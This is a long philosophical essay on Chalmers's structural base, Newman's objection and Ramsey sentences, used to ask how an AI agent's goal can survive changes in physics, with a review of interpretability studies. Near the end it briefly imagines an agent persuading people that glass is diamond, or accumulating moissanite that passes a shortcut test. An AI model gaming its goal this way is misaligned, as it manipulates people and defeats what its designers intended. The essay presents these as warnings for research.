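Lewis describes the world as points at certain distances from each other, and natural properties that some of those points have. Carnap put naturalness into the description, while Lewis treated it as a limit on what words can refer to. Chalmers is surprised that Lewis never replaced the distances with variables as well. That change gives what Chalmers calls the Carnap-Lewis world-sentence, in which "natural" is the only word left outside logic and mathematics. Chalmers thinks Carnap might have reached something similar in the second volume of the *Aufbau*, which he planned around physics but never wrote.

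The Carnap-Lewis sentence contains no word for laws because Lewis thought that the pattern of events settles what the laws are. On his view, they are the regularities in whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity with strength. Chalmers thinks that the same pattern of events is compatible with different laws. A universe containing only one particle, which drifts forever in a straight line, shows the appeal of his view. Its history would be the same with or without a law of gravity, but that law would affect what would have happened if there had been a second particle. To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one, so it needs some account of laws. Lewis would provide one by analyzing laws in terms of the pattern of events, whereas Chalmers includes "law" in the base.

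The other addition is experience. Lewis defined experiences by their causes and effects, but Chalmers does not think any such definition captures what they are like. In the 2010 lecture, he calls the Carnap-Lewis construction beautiful but says that it fails, partly because it cannot account for laws or experience and partly because the definitions it needs may not exist. In *Carnap's Second Aufbau and David Lewis's Aufbau*, he still disagrees with Lewis on both points but regards these as ordinary philosophical disagreements that do not defeat the project.

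### Structural Scrutability and the mixed base

Chalmers's *Glossary* defines Structural Scrutability as the thesis that all truths are scrutable from truths that contain only structural expressions. These are logical expressions, expressions for laws and causes, and an expression for what is fundamental. They do not include "I", "now" or words for experience.

Chalmers names Structural Scrutability and often calls himself a structuralist, but he thinks experience refutes the thesis. He relies on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary could learn every structural fact without leaving the room, because anyone can learn such facts from a book. According to Chalmers, she still would not know what it is like to see red, so no structural description can be a complete account of reality.

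The base Chalmers finds plausible is mixed. It adds phenomenal terms and indexicals to the structural vocabulary, along with a statement that nothing has been left out. In *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism*, he calls the resulting view causal/phenomenal structuralism, a name that makes the two theses even easier to confuse. He does endorse structuralism about physical concepts, and he says he is open to the stronger claim that physical properties are themselves structural.

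Structural vocabulary might be enough to define "diamond" in a goal, with an indexical to connect the description to the charcoal around here. On Chalmers's view, it would not be enough for a goal of preventing pain, because an agent could know the complete structure of a brain and still be unable to conclude that the brain was in pain. If Lewis is right that pain is whatever plays the pain role, structural vocabulary would cover both goals.

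Using experience to define physical terms is a particular problem for Chalmers. Stoljar argues in *Chalmers v Chalmers* that Chalmers's structuralism is inconsistent with his dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Suppose that "square" means "having the property that normally causes experiences of squareness". Then the physical truth that a box is square implies that there are experiences. But Chalmers's argument for dualism relies on the claim that physical truths imply nothing about experience. He asks readers to conceive of a zombie world, which is physically just like ours but has no consciousness. If squareness implied experience, such a world could contain no square boxes.

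Chalmers replies that the role of space also includes how things move and interact. Something in the zombie world would still play this part of the role, and he thinks that is enough for it to count as space. He says that *Constructing the World* left open whether to define space by experience alone, by physics alone or by both, and that he now leans toward both. He admits that a weak conceptual link between space and experience remains. To remove it, he turns to the physicist's concepts, such as mass\*, which are wholly structural. He regards the gap between structure and experience as basic, and everyday physical concepts are partly structural and partly experiential.

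The structural vocabulary has also changed slightly. The *Glossary* includes laws, causes and fundamentality without qualification. In the later paper, structural terms are logical and mathematical ones, "perhaps" together with terms for laws, causation, fundamentality and parthood. The Ramsey sentence for diamond contains "made of", so a programmer would find parthood useful, either as a basic term or as one defined from the others.

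### Other packages, and a warning

Philosophers who reject Chalmers's views about laws, space or experience can still accept his method, because he offers a choice of bases. Each of the three families can either stay in the base or go, if there is an adequate analysis of it in other terms. Logic, mathematics and the indexicals stay in any case. Chalmers lists five packages:

| Families that stay | Families to analyze | Who might choose it |
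|---|---|---|
| Laws | Space and time, experience | Someone who thinks all properties, including mental ones, are causal roles |
| Space and time | Laws, experience | Lewis |
| Laws, experience | Space and time | Chalmers |
| Space and time, experience | Laws | Someone who agrees with Lewis about laws but not about the mind |
| All three | None | Someone who finds all three analyses inadequate |

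Chalmers warns against accepting all three analyses at once, and Lewis's definitions show why. Physical terms refer to whatever has certain effects on observable things, observable qualities are whatever causes certain experiences, and experiences are whatever produces certain behavior. Causes depend on what would have happened under other conditions, which depends on the laws, and laws are regularities in space and time. The chain of definitions ends there because Lewis leaves space and time undefined. If someone defines space as whatever causes spatial experiences, the definitions become circular. Ramsey's method can handle circular definitions by replacing all the terms at once, as it did with the states of the vending machine, but that description kept the words for coins and drinks. In this case only logic and mathematics would be left, and Newman's objection would apply.

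The list also omits a base that includes experience but leaves out both laws and space. Chalmers says that this would lead to a sort of phenomenalism, the view that the world consists of experiences or of patterns among them. The description would specify experiences in detail but almost nothing about whatever lay beyond them.

The Carnap-Lewis sentence analyzes all three families, but it avoids emptiness by leaving the word "natural" undefined, so it is not a real exception to the warning. Chalmers asks why someone who accepts this undefined concept should reject others, such as "law". He also allows that there may be several equally small bases, with no fact about which is right.

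Programmers have fewer reasons than philosophers to want the base as small as possible. Removing a word means defining it in other terms, and if that definition is wrong, a goal that relies on it will be wrong too. Programmers who were unsure whether laws are just regularities could keep "law" in the base, which would only make it less elegant. They would need to remove only the words that a new physical theory might make useless, such as "charge".

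### What a role leaves out

A Ramsey sentence specifies what mass does but not what mass is. In "Ramseyan Humility", Lewis argued that a property absent from our world could do everything in another possible world that mass does here. The same Ramsey sentence would be true of both worlds, and their inhabitants could not find out by experiment which of the properties they had. Philosophers call the inner nature that would distinguish such properties a quiddity. If there are truths about quiddities, a base made of roles seems to omit them.

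Chalmers gives three possible answers. One is that the properties are simply distinct, just as two perfectly similar coins are distinct, and have no further nature for anyone to be ignorant of. If so, the Ramsey sentence and a "that's all" clause together leave out nothing that could be known. He associates this answer with Lewis and David Armstrong.

Another answer is that the properties have a further nature that nobody can grasp. No language that people understand could state truths about that nature, so the Ramsey sentence would still imply every truth that anyone could express. Chalmers considers this good enough for a project like Carnap's, which aimed to recover what can be said about the world.

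The base would have to change only if the inner natures exist and people can grasp them. The phrase "there is a property that plays the mass role" would then be incomplete, and the base would have to name the property. Some panpsychists, who hold that even the smallest physical things are conscious, believe these natures are forms of experience. If they are right, the phenomenal vocabulary might already contain a suitable word.

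The printed book divides the options more finely. *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding* refers to views with no quiddities, with thin ones, with thick ones that people can grasp, and with thick ones that they cannot. In his 2010 description of the base, Chalmers wrote that the sentence would specify some properties as experiences, then added "and some as quiddities?"

For most goals, the programmers would not need to settle this question. "The property that actually plays the charge role" refers to charge, including its inner nature, much as "whoever wrote this letter" can refer to a person the reader has never met. An agent could make diamonds without knowing more, since whatever it does to carbon depends on how carbon behaves. Only a goal that valued the inner nature itself would need the extra words. If panpsychists are right about that nature, a goal about experience might be one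 of these, and the agent would then have to care about the inner nature of matter as well as its behavior.

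## Newman's objection that pure structure says almost nothing

Chalmers keeps some words for laws and experience in his base because a description that uses only logic is true of almost any world. Max Newman proved this in 1928, a year after Bertrand Russell published an early version of the view that science reveals only the structure of the world beyond experience. Newman's objection is that any collection with enough members has every structure that logic can describe, so when we learn the world's logical structure, we learn little more than how many things it contains.

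### The proof

A purely logical description has the form "there are relations r₁, r₂ and so on such that D", where D contains only variables and logical words. Suppose D is consistent, meaning that some collection of objects, real or imaginary, fits it. We call this collection the model and the number of its members *n*.

We can pair any *n* things in the world one-to-one with the members of the model. For each relation in the model, we can then define a relation that holds between two of the things exactly when the model's relation holds between their partners. This gives the things the same pattern of relations as the model. D contains no words that could distinguish the things from their partners, so D is true of the things too.

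The proof assumes, as standard logic does, that any set of pairs counts as a relation, even if it makes no difference to anything in nature. If the world contains more than *n* things, the new relations can leave out the extra ones, unless D also limits how many things there are.

The toy world-sentence from Carnap's project shows how little this requires. With a variable in place of its one relation, and with *x*, *y* and *z* as three different things, it reads:

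∃*r* ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (*r*(*x*, *y*) & *r*(*y*, *z*) & ¬*r*(*x*, *z*))

A grandmother, her daughter and her granddaughter fit this pattern if *r* is "is the mother of". A kettle, a shoe and a candle also fit it if *r* is defined to hold only from the kettle to the shoe and from the shoe to the candle.

Many other relations also fit the pattern, although one is enough to make the sentence true. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting the pairs of an object with itself. A relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. If *x* is the kettle, *y* the shoe and *z* the candle, the relation must include two of the pairs and omit a third. The other six pairs are free, so 2⁶ = 64 relations fit, or one in eight. But the sentence doesn't specify which object is *x*, *y* or *z*, and if the objects can take the three places in any order, 280 of the 512 relations fit.

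Adding detail to the description doesn't avoid the objection. If the description specified whether the relation holds for each of the nine pairs, exactly one relation would fit for each way of assigning the objects, but that relation would exist, so the description would still be true. Likewise, a purely logical description of the whole universe would be true of any other collection with the same number of objects.

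A goal in this vocabulary would be useless. If programmers put variables in place of every non-logical word in the Ramsey sentence for diamond, including "made of", "near" and "bound", anything could count as a carbon atom under some choice of relations. The agent could not increase the amount of diamond by rearranging matter, because only the number of things in the universe would make a difference.

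### Russell's relation

According to Chalmers, Russell responded by agreeing with Newman about pure structure but saying that science gives us more than structure. Russell kept the ordinary meaning of one relation, which he called copunctuality. A physical object and a sense-datum (an item in someone's experience, such as a patch of red) are copunctual when they overlap in space and time.

Once a relation has a fixed meaning, a structural sentence can be false. If *r* means "is taller than" in the toy sentence, no three people fit the pattern, because when one person is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, the first is also taller than the third. The sentence is now about one particular relation out of the 512 possible on three objects, and that relation may or may not fit the pattern.

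Russell then has to explain how anyone understands the relation, since he can't define it by its structure. Chalmers suggests that Russell would appeal to acquaintance, his term for direct awareness of a thing. Even if we understand that relation, the others are still variables, and any part of the description that mentions only those is as easy to satisfy as before.

### Natural relations

Carnap answered the same problem by requiring relations to be natural. He called such relations "founded", meaning roughly that they correspond to something people can experience. The relation between the kettle, the shoe and the candle would not qualify, because it is just a list of pairs. Unless "founded" really is a word of logic, this solution is much like Russell's, since it also keeps a non-logical term.

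Lewis proposed his limit on what words can refer to in reply to Putnam, who had argued, much as Newman did, that one can reinterpret the words of a consistent theory so that the theory comes out true. On Lewis's view, someone can say "there is a relation" and mean "there is a natural relation" without using the word "natural".

Chalmers presents Lewis with a dilemma. By Newman's proof, a reasoner who knows only that the world contains three things can conclude a priori that the toy sentence is true. If Lewis's restriction allows that conclusion, it doesn't answer Newman's objection. If the restriction blocks it, then understanding the sentence requires a concept of naturalness, and the base contains an extra, unstated primitive term. The second option rules out only a base of pure logic, so it is harmless to someone who just wants a small base.

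The appeal to naturalness has other problems, which Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, collects from the debate over structural realism. Structural realists hold that we should accept only what we learn from our theories about the structure of the unobservable world. They hope that structure will survive when a theory turns out to be false. But Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi point out that being green and being hot once seemed to be natural properties, and that each turned out to cover several different physical conditions. Having mass may be another example. One could instead count a property as natural if current science uses it, but then properties of the ether would have been natural in the nineteenth century.

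Stathis Psillos adds that we can't tell from a structure alone whether its relations are natural. We would first have to know what the relations are, and a Ramsey sentence doesn't identify them. An agent meant to consider only natural relations would therefore need an independent way to recognize them. Weaker restrictions are easier to apply, but Melia and Saatsi conclude that excluding mathematical properties, for example, still allows too many trivial interpretations.

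### Laws, causes and experiences

Chalmers avoids the objection by keeping nomic and phenomenal terms in his mixed base. A theory with a single sentence, which Smithson takes from Grover Maxwell, shows what a nomic term adds. The theory is that if a radium atom decays, there will be a click in a suitably placed Geiger counter. With variables for "radium atom" and "decays", it becomes:

> There are properties X and Y such that, if anything has both X and Y, there is a click in a suitably placed Geiger counter.

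In Smithson's formal version, a single click anywhere makes this sentence true whatever properties X and Y are, even being a kettle and being blue. The sentence is much harder to satisfy if it begins "There are properties X and Y that some things have, and it is a law of nature that...", because no law connects a blue kettle to a click, even if both exist.

Melia and Saatsi proposed a similar remedy, adding "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence, but necessity alone is too weak. Let X be the property of being an atom, and Y the property of being next to a clicking Geiger counter. Then it is necessary that if anything has both properties, there is a click, because this is true by logic. A causal term avoids this problem, since being next to a clicking counter doesn't cause the click.

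Smithson objects to keeping nomic terms for two reasons. First, scientists often change their minds about what is a law. They once thought Newton's law of gravitation applied to any two bodies with mass, but they now know that it fails for extremely massive ones. Second, Smithson argues that a bare Ramsey sentence does not show where to insert "it is a law that", so one would have to consult the original theory, including the parts that a structural realist does not accept.

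These complaints are more serious for structural realists than for Chalmers. Structural realists want to extract the durable part of a theory that may be false, whereas Chalmers's base contains the true laws, whatever those turn out to be. He needs the concept of a law to stay the same while beliefs about the laws change.

Phenomenal terms restrict a description in another way. If *x* in the toy sentence has to be an experience of red, it cannot be a kettle. But this does little to restrict *y* and *z* unless the description also includes laws or causal relations that connect them to the experience.

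### What remains trivial

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that Newman's objection also applies to Ramsey sentences that keep some ordinary words. Most structural realists defend the version in which those words refer to observable things. As Smithson summarizes the result, such a sentence is automatically true if its implications about observable things are true and there are enough unobservable things.

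His example sentence has two parts. The first is that some object has a certain observable property, which could easily be false. The second is that there are three different unobservable things, *x*, *y* and *z*, with one relation that holds from *x* to *z* and from *y* to *z*, and another that holds from *z* to *x*. By Newman's proof, any three unobservable things are enough to make the second part true.

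The Ramsey sentence keeps the original theory's observable consequences, as Jeffrey Ketland discussed in detail in 2004, but even people who don't believe in electrons can accept those. Structural realists claim to know something more, but according to Newman's objection, all they know beyond those consequences is how many things there are.

An agent could run into the same difficulty. Suppose that its programmers keep only the words for its camera data and replace all the others with variables. Each hypothesis about the world then amounts to a prediction of the data and a claim about the minimum number of other things that exist. A goal written in the same vocabulary can depend on little except the data, so it would in effect be a goal over the agent's inputs, the kind of goal de Blanc had rejected.

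The Ramsey sentence for diamond is less vulnerable to Newman's objection because Lewis did not limit O-terms to observable things. "Made of" applies to atoms as well as to lumps of charcoal. In a universe of indivisible atoms, no atom is made of anything smaller, so nobody can make the sentence true by drawing up clever lists. An O-term protects the description only where the term applies, so the programmers need O-terms that apply to the unobservable things they care about.

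Smithson thinks structural realists can answer Newman without naturalness or laws. They usually believe in unobservable structure because of the No Miracles Argument, according to which a false theory would need a miracle to predict so many new phenomena correctly. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, for example, correctly predicted a bright spot at the center of a small disk's shadow. Realists therefore believe that certain relations have the right structure and that this argument supports their existence. The argument does not support arbitrary lists, because they have nothing to do with the theory's success.

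To put this into the Ramsey sentence, Smithson adds a predicate N, which applies to a fact when the No Miracles Argument provides direct evidence for it. He tries it on a small theory of inheritance in pea plants, in which each parent passes on one of its two height genes with equal chance, and a plant with a tall gene is tall. Without N, one could sort any large enough set of objects into "tall genes" and "short genes" to match the plants. Adding N requires a sorting that the theory's success gives us reason to believe in. N has to keep its meaning, because replacing it with a variable would make the sentence trivial again.

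This shows that structural realists who accept the argument are committed to more than a claim about how many things exist. It is less useful as an alternative to Chalmers's vocabulary. Smithson explains that Fresnel's success would be a miracle unless the unobservable relations *causally* explained the bright spot, so N relies on the idea of causation. An agent's goal that used N would also have to mention an argument from the philosophy of science.

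### Programs in rocks and walls

A computer program is another purely structural description, because it specifies which states follow which but not what the states are made of. Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system therefore implements every program. Even a rock or a wall would run WordStar, an early word processor.

One can get this result by choosing labels after the fact. Two coins take the vending machine described earlier from state A to B and back, and a drink comes out at the end. Someone could watch a wall for three seconds and label its successive conditions A, B and A. If they also labeled two gusts of wind "coins" and a falling flake of paint "a drink", the wall's record would match the vending machine's.

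Chalmers replied that a physical system implements a program only if its causes mirror the program's transitions. There has to be a mapping from the system's states, inputs and outputs to the program's that satisfies the following rule for every transition in the program:

> If the system is in a state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this causes it to enter a state that maps to S′ and to produce an output that maps to O′.

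The wall fails because the rule also covers transitions that did not happen during those three seconds. The rule requires that another gust in the last second would have produced state B again, and nothing about the wall ensures that. Chalmers holds that every system implements some program, but none implements all of them.

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), when a program's state has several components, Chalmers also requires each one to correspond to a separate part of the system. But his definition does not limit what may count as a state of a part, and it allows any mapping that satisfies the rule. Artificial neural networks are a good place to test whether this matters because researchers can read and change every number inside them.

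### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers who want to know how a network works often guess an algorithm and check whether the network carries it out. In one test case, the network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm would check whether each pair matches and then compare the two answers.

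To look for the second answer inside the network, researchers run the network on two inputs, one where the second pair doesn't match and one where it does. They then copy the part of the internal state that they think holds the answer from the second run into the first. If they have found the right part, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the correct output. The test is a version of Chalmers's rule, since it checks what the states cause.

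The answer is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the internal state into new coordinates, and make the swap there before converting back. Most use linear maps, such as rotations, but nothing in the theory requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

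- The possible inputs form a set that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Different inputs never lead to the same internal state, at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition ensures that the internal state still identifies the input, so it also determines anything an algorithm could calculate from that input. The third ensures that, whatever output the algorithm requires after a swap, some internal state will produce it. An unrestricted map can connect the two. The theorem requires enough distinct internal states to build any variable, just as Newman's argument required enough objects to build any relation.

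Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using linear functions and a more flexible type of reversible neural network. For the task with two pairs, they used a small, trained three-layer network that answered correctly more than 99 percent of the time. The natural algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third when the maps were linear, but it fitted all three almost perfectly when the maps were flexible. The most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

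The other test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size. The accuracy was 100 percent on models with random weights.

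Some attempts failed. An algorithm that stores the first object in the first pair stayed at about 50 percent on a yes-or-no question, probably because the maps were too small. The maps for the language models also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data, which suggests that the maps had partly memorized the names.

Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument that plausibly applies to causal accounts like Chalmers's too. They still accept that the network implements the algorithm under any of these maps, because a person with the map could control the network's outputs by changing the variables. But they deny that every such map explains much. A good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of faces by the natural algorithm, one would expect the child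 to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. Smithson had appealed to new predictions for a similar reason, to separate real structure from structure fitted to the facts afterward.

Programmers who wanted to attach a goal to a trained agent might search its network for whatever plays the role of carbon. With a flexible enough map from the network to chemistry, they could find a match even in a network that does not represent chemistry. A match would be evidence that the network represents carbon only if the map had to be simple, or if it also worked in situations the programmers had not used to find it.

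Limiting the search to linear maps, the obvious response, resembles the appeal to natural relations, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that it is not enough. They imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and add a neuron that records whether the sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

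Suppose this neuron's value is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the value along another direction in the model, which does control the verb, is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a new coordinate that mixes the two. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 1 to both values. The second value goes from −0.5 to +0.5, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The swap makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb, although it doesn't.

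The researchers call the result a parasite feature. Using linear maps, they found such features in real trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct account of a network, even with simple maps.

### Orbits without forces

The structure programmers are looking for may also be absent from a network that makes excellent predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

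Newton's theory explains these orbits by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on 100 small data sets whose answers depended on the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, and looked at how it generalized. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

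They also trained it to predict the force. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

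Vafa and colleagues chose this kind of test because looking inside the network can be misleading. If several different descriptions of the world can be decoded from its internal state, decoding them does not show which one the network uses. The network had the right observable consequences, but as Newman's objection shows, that establishes little else.

The experiment leaves open the possibility that training on predictions can produce a model with forces in it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were next to each other. The network learned the arrangement of the bins only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

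Liu's team gave their networks exact coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's laws need only the last two, if these are close together in time. With a longer history, a network can do what Johannes Kepler did and fit an ellipse to the whole path. The researchers checked how well a linear function could read each kind of quantity from the network's internal state:

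| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Both kinds of network could predict orbits, but they represented different things. The setting was simple, with one planet and one time step, and the researchers had to know in advance which quantities to look for. Even so, the networks with the longer history predicted more accurately, so a programmer choosing by accuracy would have picked one that fits ellipses. If the goal mentioned force, the programmer could still have found something in that network that matched the force with an R² of 0.9 and mistaken it for the network's representation of force.

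## The argument that a structural base survives new physics

A base with words for laws, causes and experience escapes Newman's objection, because a description in those words can be false. That alone doesn't keep an agent's goal steady when physics changes. The following argument for the stronger claim is a reconstruction, which applies Chalmers's views on scrutability and primary intensions to an agent's goal:

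1. Whatever physics turns out to be true, the base vocabulary can describe the world completely.
2. Given that description, an ideal reasoner can tell what the terms in the goal pick out.
3. This pattern of verdicts, one for each scenario, fixes the goal. The theory people held when they gave the agent its goal does not.

If all three premises are true, a discovery in physics tells the agent which scenario is actual and leaves the goal alone. A scoring rule of the same form as AIXI-atomic's shows how:

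score(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | data) × D(*s*, *a*)

The sum now runs over scenarios *s*, and D(*s*, *a*) is the amount of whatever "diamond" refers to in *s* that action *a* would produce. New evidence changes the probabilities but not the amounts. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that atoms are indivisible and 0.3 that they have nuclei, and it considers turning a ton of graphite into diamond. A competent speaker would call the product diamond in either case, so the action scores one ton both before and after the agent learns about nuclei. A handwritten rule that counts only indivisible carbon atoms would give the action a score of 0.7 tons before the discovery and almost zero after it.

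### What survival can mean

A goal could survive a change in physics in three ways. The structural base might still be able to describe the world, something in the world might still fit the role the goal describes, or only the things people intended might fit that role. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and premise 1 covers only the first.

Phlogiston shows why a description is not enough to anchor a goal. Suppose a chemist in 1770 had told an agent to remove the phlogiston from a room. An ideal reasoner with a complete description of the room could easily interpret this instruction and would conclude that there was never any phlogiston to remove, so the agent would still have its goal but nothing to do.

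In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two minerals of different composition, now known as jadeite and nephrite. English speakers went on calling both jade. An agent with the goal of making jade could therefore make whichever was cheaper, even if its owner had only ever seen the other and wanted more of that.

Premise 2 guarantees a verdict in such cases, but the programmers may not like it. This risk is greatest when the role comes from a false theory.

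### Describing unknown physics

Premise 1 requires a base that works for the worlds the agent might be in, not only for ours, because the agent does not know which world it is in. Chalmers's *Glossary* calls this Generalized Scrutability, the thesis that a limited vocabulary is enough for every scenario, actual or not.

A base for all scenarios may need more words than a base for our world. Chalmers discusses Edenic redness, a simple quality spread over an apple's surface just as it appears to be. Our world arguably contains no such quality, so a base for our world can leave it out, but a base for all scenarios would need a word for it, and perhaps words for other things nobody has imagined.

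The *Glossary* also suggests modeling a scenario as a set of equivalent sentences in the base vocabulary, each complete enough to leave no question open. On this model, the base can describe every scenario by definition. But premise 1 covers every way physics might turn out, and the definition cannot show that each of these is a scenario. A physics without causation would be a difficult test, because the base relies on causal and nomic words.

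The history of physics somewhat supports premise 1. Newtonian mechanics, relativity and quantum theory disagree about what exists, but physicists have stated all three as mathematical laws, so Ramsey's method applies to each. But these three cases, all from within a few centuries, are weak evidence about a theory that a much more capable intelligence might discover.

### How people settle what water is

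Chalmers's main argument for premise 2 uses a procedure he calls frontloading, which moves background evidence into the "if" part of a conclusion. Suppose someone reads a description of a glass and concludes that it holds water, but relies on having learned elsewhere that the local lakes contain H2O. They can instead conclude that *if* the description is true and the lakes contain H2O, there is water in the glass. They can know this without the evidence about the lakes. And if the description is complete enough to imply what the lakes contain, the clause about the lakes is redundant.

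In *The Frontloading Argument*, Heck considers this argument perhaps the most important in the book, but argues that it cannot establish its conclusion. Heck also doubts the conclusion, but does not try to refute it in the paper.

A different objection comes from externalism, the view that the content of people's thoughts depends partly on their causal contact with the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes externalism as the more popular position. Primary intensions already allow for some of this dependence, since "water" picks out XYZ if XYZ fills the lakes. In 2014 the philosopher Laura Schroeter objected that strong forms of scrutability also depend on a controversial view of how people should answer questions like "what is *x*?", and that externalists have good reason to reject that view.

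*Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori* (Rupert 2016) explains the alternative Schroeter had developed in earlier papers. On her view, someone who understands "water" can look back over how they and others have used the word and work out the best interpretation, rather than relying on a fixed recipe for applying it in every possible world. Schroeter compares this to improvisation, because the result depends on what happens along the way.

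Aristotle thought water was a basic configuration of prime matter, yet he was talking about the stuff we call water. Schroeter argues that Aristotle's concept could have represented a fundamental substance, a mixture of things that merely look alike, or even a process, depending on what his surroundings were actually like. She also imagines a world whose lakes and rivers hold a jumble of different chemicals. People there might reasonably conclude that water is a culinary kind, defined by its use in drinking and cooking. To decide what counts as water in other worlds, they would look for something drinkable, while we would look for a particular chemical.

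Chalmers replies that these people have a different concept of water from ours. To defend this without simply assuming that concepts have fixed primary intensions, he offers a test. Let cr₁(S | E) be how confident a person is at first in a sentence S on the supposition that their total evidence will be E, and cr₂(S) how confident they are once they have that evidence. If the person is fully rational and S has kept its meaning, then:

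cr₂(S) = cr₁(S | E)

For example, someone might be 90 percent confident that the liquid in the lakes is water even if it turns out to be a mixture. If they learn only that it is a mixture, and their confidence falls to 20 percent, they have either been irrational or changed what they mean by "water". Rupert thinks the test gives the right result for parallel lines. Many people are sure that parallel lines can never meet, then give this up after studying general relativity and its geometry. In an informal poll, people said that their concept of a parallel line had changed or that they had learned an alternative one.

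But Rupert doubts that the test works in general. Working with things changes how people apply their concepts, often unconsciously, and someone could have a full description of these experiences yet be unable to predict the change. He sees no reason to count every such change as a change of meaning. He also points out that a typical person is disposed to give definite verdicts on only a limited number of cases. Infinitely many complete sets of verdicts fit these, and nothing about the person singles one out.

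The dispute does less damage to an agent's goal than to a philosopher's hope for a priori knowledge, because the agent does not need to know what we would say about every other world. Under the hypothesis that the lakes hold a mixture, the agent could consider what people who had grown up with that mixture would conclude after reflection. If premise 1 is true, the description of the scenario already includes those people and their history.

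If later usage helps determine what "diamond" means, however, an agent might find it easier to persuade people that glass is diamond than to make any diamond. Programmers would need to exclude the agent's own influence on the language, or use only what people meant before the agent began running. The second option is close to Chalmers's view, but it would also exclude anything people learned later about what they had wanted.

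### Verdicts and code

Premise 3 is false for an agent with a handwritten utility function. AIXI-atomic, for example, had only its counting rule, and nothing in the code connected that rule to the word "diamond". The premise makes more sense as a requirement for how to build an agent.

Chalmers's test also shows that a stable goal need not be a good one. AIXI-atomic updates its beliefs exactly as the equation requires, so by that standard it never changes its concepts, but it will keep applying the same wrong rule forever. Bayesianism, the theory behind the test, treats beliefs as probabilities that evidence updates. *Are scrutability conditionals rationally deniable?* similarly concludes that this theory neither conflicts with scrutability nor supports it.

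Programmers might try to supply the missing verdict directly, by adding a bridge law such as "anything with this structure is diamond". In *More Thoughts on Constructing the World*, Chalmers (2014) responds to Panu Raatikainen, a critic who asked whether the base may include such laws. Chalmers allows some, and his own base includes laws that connect physical states to experience. But separate laws for water, kangaroos and every other kind of thing would conflict with the requirement that a base use only a few families of words.

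Programmers with a single goal could manage to add one extra law, but they would still have to write it correctly for physics they had never heard of. AIXI-atomic's counting rule was an attempt at such a law. An agent might come closer to satisfying premise 3 if it received its goal as an English sentence and interpreted it as a competent speaker would, because a competent speaker can apply the sentence to some cases that nobody has listed.

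### Agents that cannot do the derivation

Even if all three premises were true of some goal, they would show only that a correct verdict exists. No real agent could store Chalmers's world-sentence, let alone draw conclusions from it. Heck calls Chalmers's idealizations extreme. Rupert raises the related problem that human reasoners cannot tell whether a claim seems certain because their concepts rule out revising it or because they have failed to imagine the evidence that would make them revise it.

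A limited agent would use shortcuts to identify diamond. Jewelers, for example, can test how well a stone conducts heat, which distinguishes diamond from glass and most imitations. But moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, often passes. An ideal reasoner who knew the stone's composition would not be fooled, but an agent that relied on the heat test and wanted as much diamond as possible could accumulate large amounts of moissanite. The difference between the ideal reasoner's verdict and the shortcut's result matters more the harder the agent searches for easy ways to score well.

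The agent would also describe the world at several levels, and Arbital reports that nobody has proposed a formal theory of probability for such multi-level maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Without one, programmers cannot precisely define when a goal keeps its meaning as the agent moves between levels or replaces one.

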